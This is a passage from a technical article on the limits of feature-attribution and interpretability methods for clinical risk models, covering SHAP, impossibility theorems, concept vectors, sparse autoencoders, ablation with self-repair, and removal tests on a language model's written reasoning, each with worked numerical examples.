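- Program 2 stores a table with the risk for each of the eight possible combinations of entries. Three rows contain 0.30 and five contain 0.10.

Both programs predict the same risk for all eight combinations. For a patient with all three entries, deleting ibuprofen lowers the risk by 0.20 in both programs, and deleting either of the other entries changes nothing. The Shapley values relative to an empty record are also the same, at 0.133 for ibuprofen and 0.033 for each of the others. But only Program 1 has an internal step that represents diabetes. To extend the model with a second diabetes drug, developers would change one line of Program 1, whereas the table in Program 2 would grow to 16 rows.

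The argument requires equal outputs on altered records as well as real ones. In the earlier insulin example, models A and B gave equal outputs for all 100 real patients but still got different scores, because deletion produced a record on which their outputs differed.

Giving equal scores to models with equal outputs is called implementation invariance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as a property of exact Shapley values, and integrated gradients have it too. DeepLIFT does not, because it passes the change in output back through the network one layer at a time, as Fan and colleagues note. Consider two tiny networks that score a patient from w warning signs and r reassuring signs:

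network 1 = max(0, w − 1 − r)

network 2 = max(0, max(0, w − 1) − r).

They always return the same score, which is 1 for a patient with three warning signs and one reassuring sign. The table compares this patient with an empty record.

| Method | Network 1: warning, reassuring | Network 2: warning, reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of all signs of one kind | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
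| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

DeepLIFT detects a difference between the networks, but its scores don't show what that difference is. The only difference is that network 2 applies an extra cut-off at zero before subtracting the reassuring signs. A method can therefore be sensitive to a model's internals without explaining its reasoning.

### What a removal can establish

If deleting an entry and changing nothing else alters the output, the output depends on that entry, at least given the rest of the record. This is true however the model works. But the test doesn't show how the entry affects the output. It may do so directly or through an intermediate step, such as classifying the patient as diabetic.

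A model may use an entry even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. The entry may be redundant, like codes A and B earlier, or it may have two effects that cancel. For example, a model could add 0.05 to the risk because a prescription indicates illness and subtract 0.05 because it indicates close medical supervision. The prescription's removal score would then be zero, although the model uses it twice.

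Averaging over many combinations doesn't fully solve this problem. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real case even though the model's output depends on it. The paper's example uses points on a ring, but six records are enough to produce the effect.

| Drug dose | Ward | Share of patients | Predicted risk |
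|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| Low | General | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| High | Intensive care | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| High | General | 0 | 0.20 |
| None | Intensive care | 0 | 0.60 |
| Low | Intensive care | 0 | 0.10 |

The model gives different risks to the two kinds of patient on the general ward, who differ only in dose. Yet with borrowed values, the SHAP value for dose is zero for every real patient. For a patient on the general ward with no drug, revealing the dose before the ward raises the expected prediction from 0.20 to 0.267, and revealing it after the ward lowers the prediction from 0.167 to 0.10. These effects cancel only because of the model's outputs for the last three records, which describe patients who are not in the data. Removing only the dose would give −0.067, so the simpler method detects a dependence that SHAP misses.

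Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column of the data independently before computing SHAP values. The shuffled table includes combinations such as "no drug, intensive care", where the dose scores 0.16. They prove that a feature with a SHAP value of zero on all such combinations can safely be dropped, and that a small average value limits how much the feature can matter. The same holds for KernelSHAP, even when it approximates the exact Shapley values poorly. However, many of the explained records are unrealistic.

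### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) gives the best-known theoretical limit. It proves that scores from complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

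A simple example with one input shows why. Models P and Q each predict a patient's risk from creatinine alone, and the patient's result is 1.4 mg/dL.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, model P | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Risk, model Q | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of 0.9, SHAP and integrated gradients both give creatinine a score of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 in both models. But a slightly higher creatinine would raise the patient's risk in model P and lower it in model Q, so using the score to tell which model you have is no better than random guessing. The assumption of a rich class is needed because such a class includes models that bend between the baseline and the patient. If the model had to be linear, a score of 0.20 would imply that risk rises with creatinine.

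Occlusion is not complete, because the scores of redundant entries don't add up to their joint effect, so the theorem doesn't formally apply to it. The example still applies, because occlusion with a replacement value of 0.9 also gives 0.20. The problem also occurs outside invented models, as Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods often performed close to random guessing on real data.

The proposed remedy is to choose a specific question and then query the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, an analyst studying the effect of a slightly higher creatinine can submit a value of 1.5 and see whether the predicted risk rises. This requires only black-box access, so the theorem's limits on what an analyst can infer from a list of scores don't extend to what the analyst can learn from the model's outputs.

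In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what a reader must already know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions the reader would otherwise have considered possible. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for sufficiently shallow trees. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the function's slope and curvature have known limits. The negative results hold even when the reader has any finite number of explanations.

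In the creatinine example, suppose the developer guarantees that the predicted risk never changes by more than 0.5 per mg/dL. The risk at 1.3 must then be between 0.25 and 0.30, which rules out model Q. A hospital that buys a deep network seldom gets such a guarantee. Günther and colleagues think its absence matters less for debugging and exploration than for legal or safety-critical decisions, where people expect to rely on the explanation.

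Other researchers have questioned the theorem's assumptions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete relative to a fixed baseline, linear, and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. For a smooth model, every such method returns

scores = gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder,

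where the remainder can grow with the model's curvature. For model P, which is a straight line, the first term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the remainder is zero. For model Q, the first term is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the remainder must be 0.45 to produce the same total.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They define scores for simple models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other models from these. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature has the patient's value and all others vary. The approach gives researchers more freedom to design scores, but it doesn't solve the problem of P and Q. These models have only one input, so there is nothing to average over and the score is the prediction itself, 0.30 for both.

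*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to describe a highly nonlinear model. It argues that the problem is worse, since standard scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which would give redundant codes such as A and B their joint credit if an analyst knew to group them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) addresses a different criticism by redefining SHAP to avoid the known cases where it gave unsatisfactory results.

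Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove another impossibility result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. (They describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.) To see why no ranking can meet all three conditions, suppose diabetes codes and insulin prescriptions are interchangeable as predictors, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying more on the codes and the other more on the prescriptions. A faithful ranking must put the codes first for one model and the prescriptions first for the other, so it isn't stable.

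Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. This suits researchers who want to know which features are useful for predicting a disease, but not a hospital examining one purchased model, because the average describes models the hospital doesn't use.

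### Concept vectors in a kidney-injury model

Researchers can use methods that examine a model's internals to test whether it represents something that isn't an input, such as a patient's sex when the record has no entry for it. Occlusion can't test this because there is no entry to delete.

Mincu and colleagues tested this in the recurrent network whose occlusion and gradient rankings they compared. They adapted a method from image recognition called TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"):

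1. Choose hospital stays that show a concept, such as treatment with antibiotics, and similar stays that don't.
2. Run the network on both groups and record the activations, the numbers inside one of its layers, over a period such as the 24 hours before kidney injury.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart from these activations. The direction in which it separates them is the concept vector.
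4. Repeat the training with shuffled labels. If the real classifier does significantly better, the network encodes the concept.

The presence of a concept in a patient is the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the change in the patient's activations, for instance over the past 24 hours. The concept's influence is the rate at which the predicted risk changes as the activations move along the vector.

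A layer can encode a concept without that concept influencing the prediction. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the predicted risk depends only on a₁. If a₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men, a classifier can identify each patient's sex perfectly from a₂, but changing a₂ never changes the risk. Mincu and colleagues confirmed on simulated data with two concepts and two outcomes that the influence score stayed near zero when the concept was irrelevant to the outcome.

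They then tested four concepts on the clinical network, which had an AUROC of 0.798.

| Concept | Encoded in the network? | Influence on predicted kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Yes | Clearly positive |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen | Yes, but less accurately | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics | Yes, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 | Some |
| Sex | No significant result | – |

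The kidney-injury concept was included as a check on the method and is deliberately circular, since the network was trained to predict kidney injury. In one patient, the activations moved towards the antibiotic vector near the time of the kidney injury rather than when the drug was given. The vector may therefore represent severe infection or general deterioration more than the prescription itself.

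Sex was not an input, and no version of the classifier reliably separated women from men. Mincu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that the network doesn't use sex, because their patients may have been too varied or the period badly chosen. They add that analysts can keep redefining a concept until it gives a significant result, and that poorly matched groups can produce a vector that represents something else, such as age.

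### An atlas of internal features

*TRAIL-UKB* catalogues whatever features it can find in a model, whereas concept vectors find only what someone chose to look for. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 2.23 million parameters on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank participants. Delphi-2M inspired the design, but this model uses both earlier and later events to fill in hidden diagnoses, so its features may not exist in Delphi-2M.

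Each layer holds 256 numbers at each event. These are hard to interpret individually because each can help represent many things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer. It converts the 256 numbers into 4,096 feature activations, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from the few that are active. On average, 15 features were active at a time in one layer and 21 in the other. Of the 8,192 features in the two layers, 7,712 were active at least once.

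The decomposition preserved nearly all of the model's behaviour. When the rebuilt numbers replaced the originals in a layer, the model's top prediction stayed the same more than 98% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the original model, not diagnostic accuracy. The model's top prediction matched the patient's real diagnosis in 18.3% of masked cases.

Finding what a feature represents requires comparing its activity with a baseline. One feature is active almost only on diagnoses of acid reflux, and 99.6% of its activity, weighted by strength, occurs in patients who also have gastritis (inflammation of the stomach). The expected figure for reflux diagnoses is 31.2%, so the feature represents reflux in patients with gastritis.

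Another feature represents a recording artefact. Self-reported diagnoses account for 98.6% of its activity, which is concentrated on events dated 1 July. Illnesses don't start unusually often on that day, so the pattern suggests that the database uses this date when the true one is unknown. An analyst deleting diagnoses one at a time would be unlikely to discover this, because the artefact is in the date, not the diagnosis.

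The catalogue is one of several possible descriptions of the model. The researchers trained the autoencoders three times on the same transformer and matched the resulting features. Of 18,802 feature instances with at least 100 activations, 53% recurred in at least two fits and 37% in all three. These percentages count a recurring feature once for each fit in which it appears. If each set of matching features is counted once, 30% recurred in at least two fits. Because the transformer was the same each time, the variation comes from the method of decomposition. Features for single diagnoses were the most stable, with 77% recurring, and all the examples described here appeared in all three fits.

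### Editing the input and steering the feature

*TRAIL-UKB* distinguishes editing the input, which shows what activates a feature, from steering the feature, which shows how it affects the predictions. In the editing experiment, the researchers removed evidence from records where the feature was active and added evidence to records where it was inactive. They then ran the unchanged transformer again and checked whether the feature was active. This is occlusion with the effect measured on an internal feature instead of the predicted risk.

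| Feature | Active after removing evidence | Active after adding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma recorded in spring | 74.2% (date moved to February) | 80.5% (moved to April) |
| Reflux with gastritis | 68.0% (earlier gastritis deleted) | 98.4% (gastritis inserted) |
| Appendicitis in younger people | 0% (age changed to 60) | 96.1% (changed to 20) |
| Self-reported diagnosis on 1 July | 0% (moved to 15 June) | 90.6% (moved to 1 July) |

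The 68.0% for gastritis understates the deletion's effect, because only 42 of the 128 records contained an earlier gastritis diagnosis to delete and the other 86 were unchanged. The figures imply that the deletion switched off the feature in 41 of those 42 records.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the layer's activations directly:

new activations = old activations + α × typical strength × feature direction,

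with α between −2 and 2. They hid the target diagnosis first, so that the model had to predict it. Adding the asthma, reflux or appendicitis feature raised the model's score for the matching diagnosis, and subtracting it lowered the score.

Adding the features also raised those scores at positions where a different diagnosis was hidden, so the effects were not specific to the right context. Hiding the diagnosis had already made the features inactive, so subtracting their directions pushed the activations into a state the model may never reach by itself, rather than turning the features off. Occlusion has a similar problem, since the altered record can describe a patient who could not exist.

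The researchers reported steering results for those three features but not for the 1 July feature. Their results therefore show what activates the artefact, but not whether it affects the model's predictions. An analyst could test this from outside the model by moving the dates of self-reported diagnoses by two weeks and comparing the predicted risks.

In a separate analysis, recording patterns did affect an output. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the transformer's activations to identify treatment-resistant depression, which they defined using prescriptions. They then rewrote the classifier's score exactly as a weighted sum of the features. The ten features they chose to display included ones for anxiety and back pain, but also one for events dated from 1997 to 2005 and one for diagnoses recorded in primary care. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.643, so the result is more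 an example of what the method can find than evidence about depression.

Sparse autoencoders don't always describe a model's internals. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) fit one to the input series and use only the black-box model's outputs. They usefully distinguish what a model encodes from why it makes a prediction, and test the second by changing one learned concept at a time. But because their method doesn't use the model's activations, the concepts belong to the autoencoder, and the method could not distinguish Program 1 from Program 2.

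### Removing parts of the model

Analysts with full access can also disable part of a trained network and measure the change in its output. This involves no retraining, unlike the ablation studies of DeepMind and of Zeiler and Fergus. The remaining parts can still compensate during the same run, an effect called self-repair. Fan and colleagues, citing earlier work on language models, describe self-repair as especially common in attention.

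Attention compensates partly because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose an attention layer gives weights of 0.45 to a diabetes code, 0.45 to an insulin prescription and 0.10 to everything else. The first two carry a signal of 1 and the rest carry 0, so the layer's output is 0.90. If an analyst blocks attention to the diabetes code, the other weights grow to add up to 1 again, and insulin's weight becomes 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. The output falls by only 0.08, although the code had supplied 0.45 of the original 0.90.

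Later parts of a network can also compensate for a disabled part, which is called self-repair. Suppose one part adds 2 to the log-odds, and a later part adds 1.5 only when the first is disabled. Disabling the first part then lowers the log-odds by 0.5. If the analyst also holds the later part at its original output of zero, the log-odds fall by 2. The drop of 2 measures what the first part contributed to this prediction, while the drop of 0.5 measures how much the prediction depends on that part when the rest of the network can respond. Unlike redundancy in the record, self-repair can happen even when only one entry carries the information.

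It is unclear how much self-repair matters in clinical models. Fan and colleagues suspect that self-repair caused DeepLIFT's poor results on models with attention. But GIM, which is designed to account for self-repair, ranked first only on a model without attention, where it is practically the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. Fan and colleagues suggest that GIM's benefits may appear only in much larger transformers.

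### Removing text from a language model

Language models make one more kind of removal possible, because many write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and a guideline, then writes these steps:

1. Creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.4.
2. That is a rise of 56%.
3. The rise exceeds the guideline's limit of 50%, so the patient has a kidney injury.
4. The patient should stop taking ibuprofen.

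If an analyst deletes the guideline from the context and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the guideline, or it may have learned the 50% limit during training.

Deleting a written step raises a similar difficulty. If the analyst removes step 2 and keeps step 3, the answer will probably stay the same because step 3 already contains the conclusion. If the analyst removes everything from step 2 onwards and lets the model continue, it may write step 2 again. A stricter test is to remove all the steps and require an immediate answer. If the model still recommends stopping ibuprofen, it can reach that answer without writing its reasoning down, though it may have used the written steps in the original run.

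To test whether the model's answer depends on the written text, the analyst can replace "56%" with "20%" in step 2 and let the model continue from there. If it now advises continuing the drug, its answer depends on the text. The same model could also reach the right answer without any text but follow the text when it is there.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the answer can change even if the analyst removes nothing. If a model recommends stopping the drug in 70 of 100 runs with a step and 60 of 100 without it, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. If the answer stays the same after the analyst removes every written step, some unwritten computation can produce it, but the analyst doesn't know whether that computation compared creatinine with a limit or relied on the word "ibuprofen" in the notes. The analyst can distinguish the two by editing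 the notes, but needs access to the model's activations to trace the steps in between.
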